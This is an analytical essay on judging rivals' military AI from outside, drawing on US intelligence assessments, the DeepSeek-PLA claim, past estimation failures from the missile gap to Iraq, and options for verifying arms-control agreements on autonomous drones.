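In the directive's terms, the PLA is unlikely to have fielded the software. But poor training could explain the trouble with unplanned targets just as well as a lack of software. If the analyst drops that row, the probability of "fielded" rises to 46 percent, which the directive calls a "roughly even chance." Because one doubtful piece of evidence can change the official wording, the analyst should have low confidence in the judgment.

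The intercepted complaints would change the result far more. They are 20 times as likely if the PLA has fielded the software as if it has only prototypes, because soldiers seldom complain about software they don't have. Adding them to the other four pieces of evidence raises the probability of "fielded" from 33 to 91 percent. If the agency looked for such complaints and found none, the probability would fall only from 33 to 23 percent, because in this example the agency would miss them 60 percent of the time even if the software were fielded.

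Multiplying is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. The paper and some of the purchase requests could come from the same project, and the calculation would then count that project twice. The method also doesn't guarantee better judgment. A 2019 experiment by Mandeep Dhami and colleagues with 50 intelligence analysts found mixed evidence that it reduced bias, and it may have made some judgments less consistent. Its clearest benefit here is showing which evidence is worth looking for.

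### What American assessments say about China and Russia

US intelligence agencies publish an unclassified threat assessment every year. The latest (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) uses information available up to March 14, 2026. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), has more detail on the PLA but mostly describes 2024. The table groups both reports' main statements on AI by subject.

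| Statement | Source | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| China wants to replace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030 | U.S. Intelligence Community | Aims, for the whole country |
| China is the most capable competitor in AI | U.S. Intelligence Community | Capability, but not specifically military |
| AI has influenced targeting in recent conflicts | U.S. Intelligence Community | Use in war, with no country named |
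| People must keep control of AI, and its risks need attention before broad deployment | U.S. Intelligence Community | Safety, as general advice |
| The PLA's main operational concept relies on AI to analyze information quickly for commanders | Pentagon | Aims |
| Unmanned systems advertised with AI generally still need people to set fixed targets, pilot them or give extensive inputs | Pentagon | Capability |
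| The PLA kept "experimenting" with AI-enabled capabilities throughout 2024 | Pentagon | Capability, at the trial stage |
| Chinese industry is developing AI capabilities and delivering them to the PLA | Pentagon | Delivery, a step toward fielding |
| The PLA is "investing in and fielding" automated detection and tracking from satellites | Pentagon | Fielding |

The Pentagon judged that the AI features advertised for systems at the 2024 Zhuhai air show were either hopes for the future or modest abilities for narrow tasks. This is more useful than a general statement that China is advancing, because it distinguishes what was advertised from what the systems can do. But the Pentagon doesn't say how it reached this judgment, and its analysts may have relied on the same brochures and displays as everyone else.

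The table's only clear statement about fielding concerns satellites, and even that one combines two stages in the phrase "investing in and fielding". Software that finds a ship in a satellite image could supply a targeting system, but it is not evidence that a brigade has software to propose which ship to attack. The Pentagon wrote that the PLA was still developing its theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare as a whole. That best fits "prototypes only" for 2024, but much could have changed since.

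Some of the wording is hard to classify. The Pentagon writes of "AI and unmanned systems which increasingly appear in PLA exercises and training." This could mean that AI appears in more exercises, or only that drones do. Elsewhere it writes that the PLA is "almost certainly" working to improve its wargames with AI. If the Pentagon is using the directive's scale, that means a probability of at least 95 percent that the PLA is trying to improve them, which does not show whether it has succeeded.

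The threat assessment contains nothing specific about AI in the PLA's ordinary units or about Russian military AI. Its closest reference is a remark that "remotely operated or autonomous weapons systems" in Ukraine have forced both sides to adapt within weeks. That phrase covers drones flown by a remote pilot as well as drones that fly themselves, so it supports no claim about target selection. American agencies must have known about Russia's V2U drone, since Ukrainian intelligence had published its examination of one nine months earlier. The drone's absence from the assessment therefore shows only that the agencies left it out. They offer policymakers more information in a classified setting.

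Omissions also make it hard to compare one year's assessment with the next. In 2025, as Dawn reported, the agencies thought the PLA probably planned to use large language models to create fake news. The 2026 edition leaves out AI disinformation, as Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) points out. Directive 203 requires analysts to explain changes in their major judgments, but readers cannot tell whether the agencies changed their minds or cut the topic. Both editions do describe the PLA's progress toward being able to seize Taiwan as "steady but uneven," so readers can see that this judgment has not changed.

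Both documents contain little about safety. The threat assessment's remarks about human control are recommendations, and the Pentagon's main passages on AI do not cover how the PLA tests its software or what happens when it fails. Neither document can support a claim that Chinese military AI is safe or that it is reckless.

### The claim that DeepSeek helps China's military

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" help to the Chinese armed forces and intelligence services, and would probably continue to do so. The official spoke anonymously and released no documents. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, which reprints the Reuters report, shows that the official made several claims, some much easier to check than others.

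Procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers reportedly mention DeepSeek more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify the count, but outside researchers have since found many such notices, so the figure is plausible. The mentions are weak evidence that DeepSeek cooperates with the PLA, since anyone can download its models.

The official answered that objection by saying that DeepSeek's help went "above and beyond open-source access" and that the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. If true, this would show real cooperation. But the official did not name an institution, a contract or a date, so nobody outside the government can check the claim. It is even harder to establish that DeepSeek helped "willingly," because distinguishing eager help from help given under pressure would take evidence from inside the company.

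The official introduced the claim about military support with "we understand," which is not one of the directive's probability terms, and gave no confidence level. The directive applies to analysts' written products, so officials speaking to reporters don't have to follow it. Readers therefore can't tell whether the agencies were nearly certain or had made a low-confidence judgment that reached the press without its caveats.

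Such details matter in the claims about DeepSeek's chips. The official said that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of Nvidia's restricted H100 chips and had tried to get around export controls through shell companies in Southeast Asia, but declined to say whether it had succeeded. Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 claimed by the chief executive of another AI startup. Nvidia said its review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

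In December the Pentagon reported that DeepSeek and its parent company had stockpiled about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper series, "of various types." That series includes both the H100 and the H800, so the figure doesn't settle the dispute. The startup executive had used the same round number in January, and the Pentagon gives no source for its figure, which may be an independent estimate or a repetition of his.

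Later American decisions add a little support for the claim of military help. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organizations. According to Morales (2026), in *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List*, the reason was DeepSeek's support for China's military and intelligence operations. Officials from several departments presumably found the case good enough to act on. But the State Department has a seat on the panel, so the decision is not independent of the original claim. The rules also require only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company is a threat, which is well short of proof.

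The administration then held off on the listing, reportedly to avoid friction with Beijing, so its decision is not evidence that the case was weak.

In October 2026 the United States banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies, and China criticized the ban (ABC News, *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*, 2026). The publicly stated reasons included servers in China and the chance that Beijing could obtain sensitive data (Chan, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*, 2026). Those risks would exist even if DeepSeek had never helped the PLA, so the ban does not corroborate the official's statement.

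There are good reasons to keep the evidence secret. If the official had quoted an email between DeepSeek and a PLA institute, Chinese investigators would have looked for everyone who had seen it and for the security weakness that exposed it. Informants can be killed if they are found. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. Governments also sometimes need to warn people before they can safely explain how they know. In early 2022 American officials correctly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine while withholding much of their evidence.

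But the evidence is secret, so outsiders cannot judge how strong it is. The official could have made the same statement after seeing a signed contract or after merely drawing a suspicion from public tenders. The official also spoke during a trade war, when Washington had an interest in portraying a successful Chinese company as a threat, and risked little by being wrong because the statement was anonymous. DeepSeek would struggle to disprove an accusation with no names or dates. It did not answer Reuters' questions about its chips or privacy practices, but that is weak evidence against it because companies often ignore such questions.

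The government could have disclosed more without exposing a source, including its confidence level, whether the agencies disagreed, and the general type of services, such as training staff or adapting a model. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee did something like this for Zhipu in November 2026. They kept one annex classified but described the reported visits behind their judgment and said their confidence was moderate, so readers could weigh the evidence.

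A government that has seen none of the secret evidence for the claim that DeepSeek works for the PLA could still reasonably keep DeepSeek off its sensitive networks, because the precaution does little harm if the claim is false. It would need better evidence before telling its public that the claim is true, and a US ally could ask to see the intelligence first.

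## Past errors in judging hidden weapons programmes

Secret intelligence could mislead even an ally that saw it. In October 2002 American agencies told policymakers that Iraq had biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, and both judgments were false. Four decades earlier the same agencies had forecast dozens of times as many Soviet missiles as existed. They have also underestimated weapons programs, and outside experts have made mistakes just as large. The truth eventually came out in the four cases below, so readers can see where the reasoning went wrong.

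### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could reach the United States. American intelligence had missed nearly every important Soviet breakthrough of the period, according to David (2020). That December the agencies judged that the missile program had "an extremely high priority" and might be a crash effort. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country had "organized the mass production" of these missiles. In June a CIA paper accepted this as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a formerly secret CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975).

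The agencies could track Soviet test flights, but they had not found any launch sites outside the test range. Their forecasts in February 1960 therefore depended on guesses about how many missiles Soviet leaders wanted and how many the factories could make. The agencies assumed one plant was producing missiles for their low figures and two for their high figures.

| Date | Agencies' forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 | Agencies' estimate, September 1961 | Actual launchers |
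|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (as of September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | Little increase before late 1962 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

The Air Force's figures for later years were higher mainly because it thought the Soviet Union wanted decisive superiority, while the other agencies thought it wanted a force large enough to deter an attack or strike first. By August 1960 the Air Force expected 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, the CIA's director 400, and the Army and Navy 200. Bird and Bird note in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the services expected these estimates to affect their shares of the defense budget. The Army and Navy came closest, but they had reason to prefer a low figure whatever the evidence showed, so coming closest doesn't prove that their analysis was better.

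Some of the reasoning was good. In 1959 a panel of outside experts concluded that the Soviets were not running a crash program, because they had made only 15 test flights in a period when the panel had expected 20 to 30. CIA analysts estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers. Gaps in the photographs from U-2 spy planes could explain why nobody had found the launch sites, but not why there was so little sign of an effort that large. The Air Force replied that the agencies were missing the evidence.

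The main mistake was to assume that the Soviets would deploy large numbers of the SS-6, the missile they kept testing. It was a good rocket but cumbersome as a weapon, and it could not be kept fuelled for long. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile. An analyst who sees repeated tests of China's Atlas drone swarm could make the same mistake, because its developers may be using it to learn how to build something else.

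Satellite photographs largely settled the question of how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. The first successful Corona mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported in 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. That September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, cut the US intelligence agencies' estimate to 10–25 launchers. The agencies had good coverage of only a little over half of the likeliest deployment areas, but they now knew what a launch site looked like. The new estimate was still too high, but their forecast for mid-1963 proved correct. The photographs also supported their earlier estimate of 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles,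 most of them within range of Europe.

Satellites could not settle a dispute about a drone's software in this way. The argument about missing construction workers would not apply either, because a small team can write targeting software.

### Iraq in 2002

In their October 2002 estimate, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, had biological weapons and mobile laboratories to make them, and had probably stockpiled up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq and found no biological weapons stockpiles, no substantial chemical stockpiles and no attempt to revive the nuclear program after 1991. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, found that almost the only correct judgment was that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the United Nations range limit.

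The agencies overestimated Iraq's weapons programs in 2002 partly because they had underestimated its nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated program. After the war they learned that Iraq had hidden such a program and had been much closer to a bomb than they had thought. It was reasonable to suspect in 2002 that Iraq was hiding weapons again. But the commission found that this suspicion had become a presumption, so that analysts wanted proof that Iraq did not have the weapons, and some treated contrary evidence as a sign of concealment.

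Iraq's purchase of high-strength aluminum tubes is the clearest example. Most US intelligence agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets, and their dimensions and material exactly matched those of tubes in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts called Iraq's explanation a cover story. But Iraq would have given that explanation whether it was building centrifuges or rockets, so the explanation was almost no evidence either way. The matching dimensions were strong evidence for rockets, and the Iraq Survey Group later concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

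In 2002, some analysts treated a lack of evidence as a sign that weapons were hidden. A failed search is less informative when an opponent is good at hiding things, but it still isn't evidence that the weapons exist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts think there is an 80 percent chance of hidden weapons, and that a search would miss them 90 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, they should lower their estimate to 78 percent. After ten independent searches that all find nothing, they should lower it to 58 percent.

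The sources were also poor. Nearly everything the agencies had on Iraq's alleged mobile biological laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. People inside the agencies knew of doubts about him before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations, but nobody told Powell. The president's daily briefings made weak evidence look stronger because successive articles seemed to confirm one another even when they came from the same source.

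A Senate committee also concluded that the main judgments were "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting" (Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). The nuclear judgment was labelled "moderate confidence," but readers could not tell from the label how little evidence supported it. Directive 203, first issued in 2007, now requires analysts to explain such weaknesses. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the assessments. That finding relied partly on the analysts' own statements, and people may not admit, or even notice, that pressure has influenced them.

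Concluding that a Russian drone chooses its own targets because it contains an Nvidia module would resemble the mistake about the tubes. Closer study pointed to one use for the tubes, but may not do so for the module. Showing that a country has no target-selecting software would also be much harder than showing that it has no large chemical stockpile, because searchers can visit suspected storage sites but can't read every hard drive.

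### The Soviet biological program and the Sverdlovsk deaths

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. It then ran a very large secret programme, partly through civilian institutions under an organisation called Biopreparat.

In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed meat from infected animals, and they confiscated and burned uninspected meat at checkpoints on roads into the city. In October, American agencies heard rumors of a weapons accident, but at first they said there was too little evidence. They then reviewed satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19 (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest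 Modern Outbreak*). By 1980 they had concluded that anthrax had probably escaped from a weapons facility there.

Some outside scientists were not convinced. The CIA had asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to examine the evidence, much of which was secondhand. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. The same agencies were also accusing Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge investigators later found unsubstantiated. After Soviet doctors presented their cases in the United States in 1988, Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax.

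Meselson later helped to prove himself wrong. In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, told President George H. W. Bush that the outbreak had come from a biological weapons facility. Meselson then took a team to the city. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but local pathologists still had notes and tissue samples from autopsies, which showed that victims had inhaled the spores.

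Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, also worked out where 66 patients had been when they were exposed, and placed 60 of them in a narrow strip running about four kilometers south from Compound 19. Sheep and cattle had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. The wind blew in that direction for most of April 2 but rarely again that month. Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended military classes inside it that began on April 2. Contaminated meat could explain the illnesses, but not why so many of the affected people and animals were in the path of that day's wind.

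The agencies had been right about the source but wrong to conclude that some victims must have eaten contaminated meat after the leak. They concluded this because people kept falling ill for weeks, but spores can survive in the lungs that long before causing illness. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 1986 that up to 10 kilograms of spores had escaped, while Meselson and colleagues put the amount between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. American specialists rejected the lower estimate as far too small. The amount mattered because a small leak could have come from the defensive research that the treaty allowed.

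The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak is the closest precedent for judging a rival's safety practice from outside. The map of victims proved that something had gone badly wrong, but Meselson and colleagues could not tell from it what the compound was doing or why the anthrax had escaped. People from the Soviet program, including Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who spoke to Frontline, later explained that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in an exhaust vent. The compound therefore had a safety practice, but it failed. Outsiders could not have learned this from the absence of published safety documents, and one leak does not show how often workers made such mistakes. A smaller leak blown over empty fields might have left no victims to map.

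Leaders' assurances were unreliable even when the leaders believed them. Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said the military and the KGB had lied to him about the anthrax outbreak there that year. He also said he had believed that the production facilities had been scrapped as ordered, when the work had only moved elsewhere. A Chinese or Russian leader who promises that military AI is under control could be similarly misinformed. In 1998, six years after Yeltsin's admission, a Russian general still denied that the military had caused the outbreak.

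The program was also larger than American officials had alleged. After the accident the Soviets built a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. The United States did not learn the plant's full extent until 1995, when Kazakhstan, by then independent, let an American team visit.

A software failure may leave much less evidence than an anthrax leak. Investigators could still examine tissue samples and weather records 13 years after the outbreak. If a software fault makes a drone attack the wrong truck, the result may look like a pilot's mistake, and the drone's owners can delete the flight log. Secrecy about AI weapons is also less suspicious. The Soviet Union had to hide its biological weapons because it had agreed to a ban, but no treaty specifically bans drones that choose their own targets.

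### Russia's army before February 2022

American intelligence was right that Russia would invade Ukraine, but many analysts wrongly expected Russia to win within weeks, and some expected Kyiv to fall within 72 hours, according to Baltic Sentinel's *What the West Got Wrong About the Russia-Ukraine War*. Russian forces had retreated from around Kyiv by early April. Cohen and O'Brien (2024), in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a study for CSIS, call experts' judgments of both armies "wildly at variance with reality" and find the experts' certainty as remarkable as their error.

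Analysts had put too much faith in Russia's military modernization. They could count new tanks, aircraft and missiles, follow published reforms and watch exercises. Russia also put much on display, including the Uran-9 robot. It was much harder to find out whether trucks were maintained, soldiers were properly trained or officers' reports were truthful. In *A Brutal Examination*, Dalsjö, Jonsson and Norberg (2022) write that war "brutally exposes peacetime cheating." They list failures of logistics, equipment, morale, communications and command, and name corruption among the main causes.

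Small hidden weaknesses can add up to a large overestimate, because a unit needs everything to work at once. If an army has 1,000 armored vehicles, 70 percent of them run, 70 percent of those have fuel, and 70 percent of those have a trained crew, only 343 are ready to fight. An analyst who counted the vehicles correctly but assumed all were usable would overestimate the force nearly threefold. The same calculation applies to a stock of AI drones, some of which may have flat batteries, untrained operators or outdated software.

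Experts disagree about how much the army itself was to blame for Russia's failure in Ukraine. The Center for a New American Security (2022) described falsified reports and corruption, but also a war plan that ignored Russia's own doctrine and exercises and lacked a single commander. If the plan was the main cause, the army may have been better than it looked in the first weeks. *Brass tacks*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, blames the way Russia's civilian leaders controlled the military more than it blames equipment, doctrine and training. It is hard to separate these explanations using one failed campaign. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) replied to Cohen and O'Brien that wars are inherently hard to predict. They are, which is also a reason the experts should have been less certain.

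The failures of 2022 are a poor guide to Russian software now. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Russian Military* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the Russian military had thoroughly reorganized for a slow war of fixed positions, although it probably could not carry out large, fast-moving offensives. Software can also spread through a badly run army more easily than fuel can. A corrupt officer who sells a truckload of diesel leaves his unit without it, but once one honest team has written a working program, Russia can copy it to every compatible drone. Corruption could still affect test results and prevent units from getting the drones.

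### What each kind of error costs

Overestimating a rival can start or speed up an arms race. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once, according to Bird and Bird. By 1961, and probably as early as 1959, it was ahead in missiles. Moscow then built up its own forces, and this time American intelligence agencies underestimated the buildup. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* explains that their forecasts in the 1960s missed how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. The American buildup probably contributed to the Soviet one, though the agencies believed Soviet leaders had wanted several hundred launchers anyway.

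The other overestimates did more immediate harm. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* reports that Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, acknowledged that Congress might not have authorized the Iraq war if it had been given correct information. Before and early in the war with Russia, Western governments hesitated to arm Ukraine, which they expected to lose quickly.

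Overestimating a rival's military AI could also make a government's own weapons less safe. If American officials wrongly believed that China had fielded thousands of reliable target-selecting drones, they might rush out their own before testing them properly. The Pentagon can waive its senior review when there is an urgent military need, and an exaggerated estimate could make it appear that there is one.

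Underestimating a weapons programme leaves a country open to surprise. A government that believed the Soviet denials would have had less reason to stock vaccines and protective equipment against anthrax weapons. An army that believes all Russian drones need a pilot may spend its money on radio jammers, which won't stop a drone that flies without a radio link.

Analysts should give their best estimate of a threat, even when surprise could be very costly, and leave the caution to the minister who decides how to respond. Suppose a defense against such drones costs $1 billion, and being without it when it is needed would cost $5 billion. It is worth buying if the chance of needing it is above 20 percent, even if it probably won't be needed. If the real chance is 10 percent and analysts report 25 to be on the safe side, the minister will buy a defense that isn't worth its price, without knowing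 that the analysts had added a margin for safety.

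## What agreed verification could add

A government can learn about another country's weapons without permission, through satellites, intercepts and captured drones. With consent, the other country admits inspectors, as Kazakhstan did at the Stepnogorsk anthrax plant, hands over records or accepts monitoring equipment. A middle option is for a country to promise to leave its weapons where the other side can see them.

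### How a treaty made missiles countable

The 1979 *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, known as SALT II, limited each side to a total of 2,250 long-range missile launchers, heavy bombers and certain bomber-carried missiles from 1981. The United States never ratified it, but its rules show how negotiators dealt with things they could not see. The treaty provided for no inspectors. Each side would use its own satellites and other equipment to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with that equipment or deliberately hide weapons from it.

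The negotiators counted launchers because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but not the warheads inside a missile. If a side had developed and tested a type of launcher for missiles with several separately aimed warheads, the negotiators counted every launcher of that type as a multiple-warhead launcher, whatever it held.

An aircraft that would otherwise count as a heavy bomber was exempt from the limit only if it had a visible difference showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. A missing bomb bay, for example, might qualify. Cruise missiles were harder to handle because nobody could reliably tell a missile's range or warhead type from its exterior, and drones have the same problem.

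### What would a visible difference be for a drone?

A missing control antenna is one candidate. A pilot cannot steer by radio without an antenna, so a treaty could permit only attack drones that have one. The missing antennas were a useful clue in Zaporizhzhia, where nobody had built the drones to pass an inspection. As a treaty rule, the antenna would be easy to defeat:

- A factory could fit a cheap antenna to a drone whose software still chose the targets. The antenna would show that a person could control the drone, not that anyone did.
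- Crews could remove the antenna after the inspectors left.

Inspectors could also misread the absence of a control antenna, because drones steered by cable or flying to fixed coordinates don't need one. Some antennas sit inside the wing, where inspectors would miss them in a quick look. Satellites could not see the antenna on a small drone, so inspectors would have to examine the drones by hand.

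The absence of a camera would be better evidence, because a drone without one cannot choose a target by sight. But remote pilots also need cameras, so few armies would accept a ban on them.

Negotiators could instead borrow the rule about types. Once Russia had tested target-selecting software on one Molniya, every Molniya would count as an autonomous weapon, and nobody would have to read any code. The count would be very crude, though. If 20 of 10,000 Molniyas ran the software, the rule would count all 10,000. Russia would be unlikely to accept that, and other countries would still have to detect the first test.

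### The conflict between transparency and security

If outsiders cannot see the difference, inspectors have to look inside. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so seldom allow this. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Arming is expensive, so two rivals could both gain from a deal to limit it.
2. Each may be tempted to cheat in secret. A deal will last only if cheating is likely enough to come to light.
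3. If outside watching is good enough, the rivals can make a deal without inspectors.
4. If it isn't, inspectors need access. With enough access, they could always detect cheating.
5. Inspectors may also learn other secrets, which would help their own side in a war or an arms race.
6. A deal is therefore possible only if the least access that would deter cheating is no more than the most access that is safe to grant.

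Coe and Vaynman express the second premise as an inequality. Leaving out their discount for future payoffs, a state will keep to the deal if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Suppose a state would lose 10 units if the deal collapsed (S) and gain 30 from a new weapon (G), and the cost of a secret effort to build it (k) is 1. If the effort has a 20 percent chance of succeeding in a given period (λ), monitoring must have at least a 38 percent chance of detecting it (τ) to deter cheating. If the chance of success is 30 percent, the chance of detection must be at least 71 percent. If the state could safely accept only inspections that would catch half of all cheating, a deal would be possible in the first case but not the second. Target-selecting software is closer to the second case, because a small team may be able to write it quickly.

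The inequality may be too optimistic for software. It assumes that other states learn of a successful cheat at once, because a state with a new weapon wants to use it in bargaining. But a state might keep its targeting software secret until a war, in which case monitoring would have to catch more cheating.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. They failed to limit air and land forces, where limits would have required inspectors. Britain's Admiralty feared that inspectors would find some war stocks at "a dangerously low level."

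Iraq had a reason to obstruct inspectors even after it had given up its weapons. The office that had hidden the weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. If China refused to let foreign inspectors read its drones' code, the refusal would be similarly weak evidence that the code broke any rule, because reading the code could teach inspectors how to fool it.

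Agreed verification had a success during the Cold War. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then realized they could not accept such inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. No army is known to use a similar device for drones, which would have to show whether the software chose targets without revealing how it recognized them.

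### When the weapon resembles a civilian product

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe add that the difficulty of verification depends on how easily observers can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armies and businesses use it. Wide use matters because an inspector who examines a widespread technology may learn about many other things.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
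|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checking | Warships: agreements that relied on outside watching |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel production: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006 and cyber weapons: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone." Drones moved into it as cheap civilian models spread. The only agreement in that corner, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification system, and the Soviet Union violated it.

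They examined 29 cases and themselves rated 23 as strong support for their theory. Some of that support is thin. For example, they count the lack of any agreement on motor vehicles, though governments may never have wanted one. They also left out technologies that serve only as parts of weapons, and none of the 29 cases is about AI. Their prediction that controls on military AI face "insurmountable challenges" is therefore an extrapolation, although a reasonable one for software on small drones.

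### Objections

Better-designed inspections eased the conflict between transparency and security in 1987. A neutral inspectorate that reported only "complied" or "cheated" could ease it further, if both sides trusted that it contained no spies. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can also make agreements possible, some with light monitoring and others with intensive checks. A government that refuses inspectors one year may therefore accept them a few years later for reasons unrelated to technology.

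Skeptics argue that detection achieves little if nobody acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, contends that Washington is usually "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process (NIPP 2026). Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that a cheat who is caught will face consequences. If that happens only half the time, even perfect inspections deter much less than their inequality implies.

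Governments can also withdraw their consent to verification. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts how Russia in 2023 suspended its part in the verification arrangements of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Inspections could not continue after that, although satellites kept working.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit what people do with such technologies instead of who has them. The drawback is that other countries can respond only after the damage is done.

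### Sealed records of each attack

A proposal from 2013 would check behavior in this way. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, accept that proving that software contains no hidden autonomous mode is "virtually impossible." They would instead have states keep evidence that a person ordered each attack:

1. An operator selects a target and orders the attack at a console. The console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
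2. A computer turns the last part of this record into a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A "glass box," a device whose design is open to everyone, stores the hash with the time of the order. The state keeps the record itself.
4. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fires.
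5. Inspectors from a treaty organization regularly check the boxes and collect the hashes.
6. After a suspicious attack, the organization asks the state for the record, computes its hash again and compares the two. The order must also have come before the shot.

This design largely avoids the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors normally collect only meaningless strings. A state would reveal a record only when someone had good reason to question an attack.

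A matching hash would prove that nobody had altered the record since the box sealed it. With matching times and a copy of the hash on the weapon, it would also be good evidence that this console was in contact with this weapon and sent an order before it fired. It would not prove that the operator made a real decision. An operator who spent two seconds on each target and approved everything the software suggested would still produce a valid record, and so would a state that staged the video before the box sealed it.

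The state could also use weapons it had never registered. If one of these drones hit a gas station and the state denied owning the drone, inspectors would have no record to request, and engineers would again have to rely on the wreckage. A missing record for a registered drone would be much stronger evidence against the state, but the state might say the recorder had broken.

The design suits a large drone that fires missiles and returns to base. A loitering munition destroys itself, usually along with any box it carries, so the console's record might be the only one to survive. Jamming could also stop the hash from reaching the drone, even if a person had chosen the target.

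In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that sealed records would deter cheating if states combined them with inspections and ordinary intelligence. They expected any violation large enough to matter strategically to be visible. This expectation was more persuasive in 2013. The Russian freelancers in Anthropic's report tested their swarm code on circuit boards, work that satellites would not detect. But an army would still have trouble hiding the training of thousands of soldiers to use such drones.

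### Hotlines, notices and the talks of 2026

Governments can also take smaller steps, known as confidence-building measures, that reveal fewer secrets. Most are meant to prevent misunderstandings rather than detect cheating.

| Measure | What it could add | What it would leave unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | A quick explanation when a drone crosses a border or attacks by mistake | Whether the explanation is true |
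| Exchange on test methods | Evidence that each side knows how to test for dangerous errors | Whether it runs those tests on its own weapons |
| Advance notice of exercises | Less alarm, and a time and place to watch | What the software does |
| Joint statement on nuclear command | A public standard that officials can cite | Whether anyone follows it |

Exchanges on test methods may be the most useful of these for judging safety. Without sharing any code, Chinese and American engineers could compare how they measure whether software confuses an ambulance with a troop carrier, using pictures of vehicles that neither army uses. But good test methods could also help a rival build better weapons, so each side would probably hold back its best ones.

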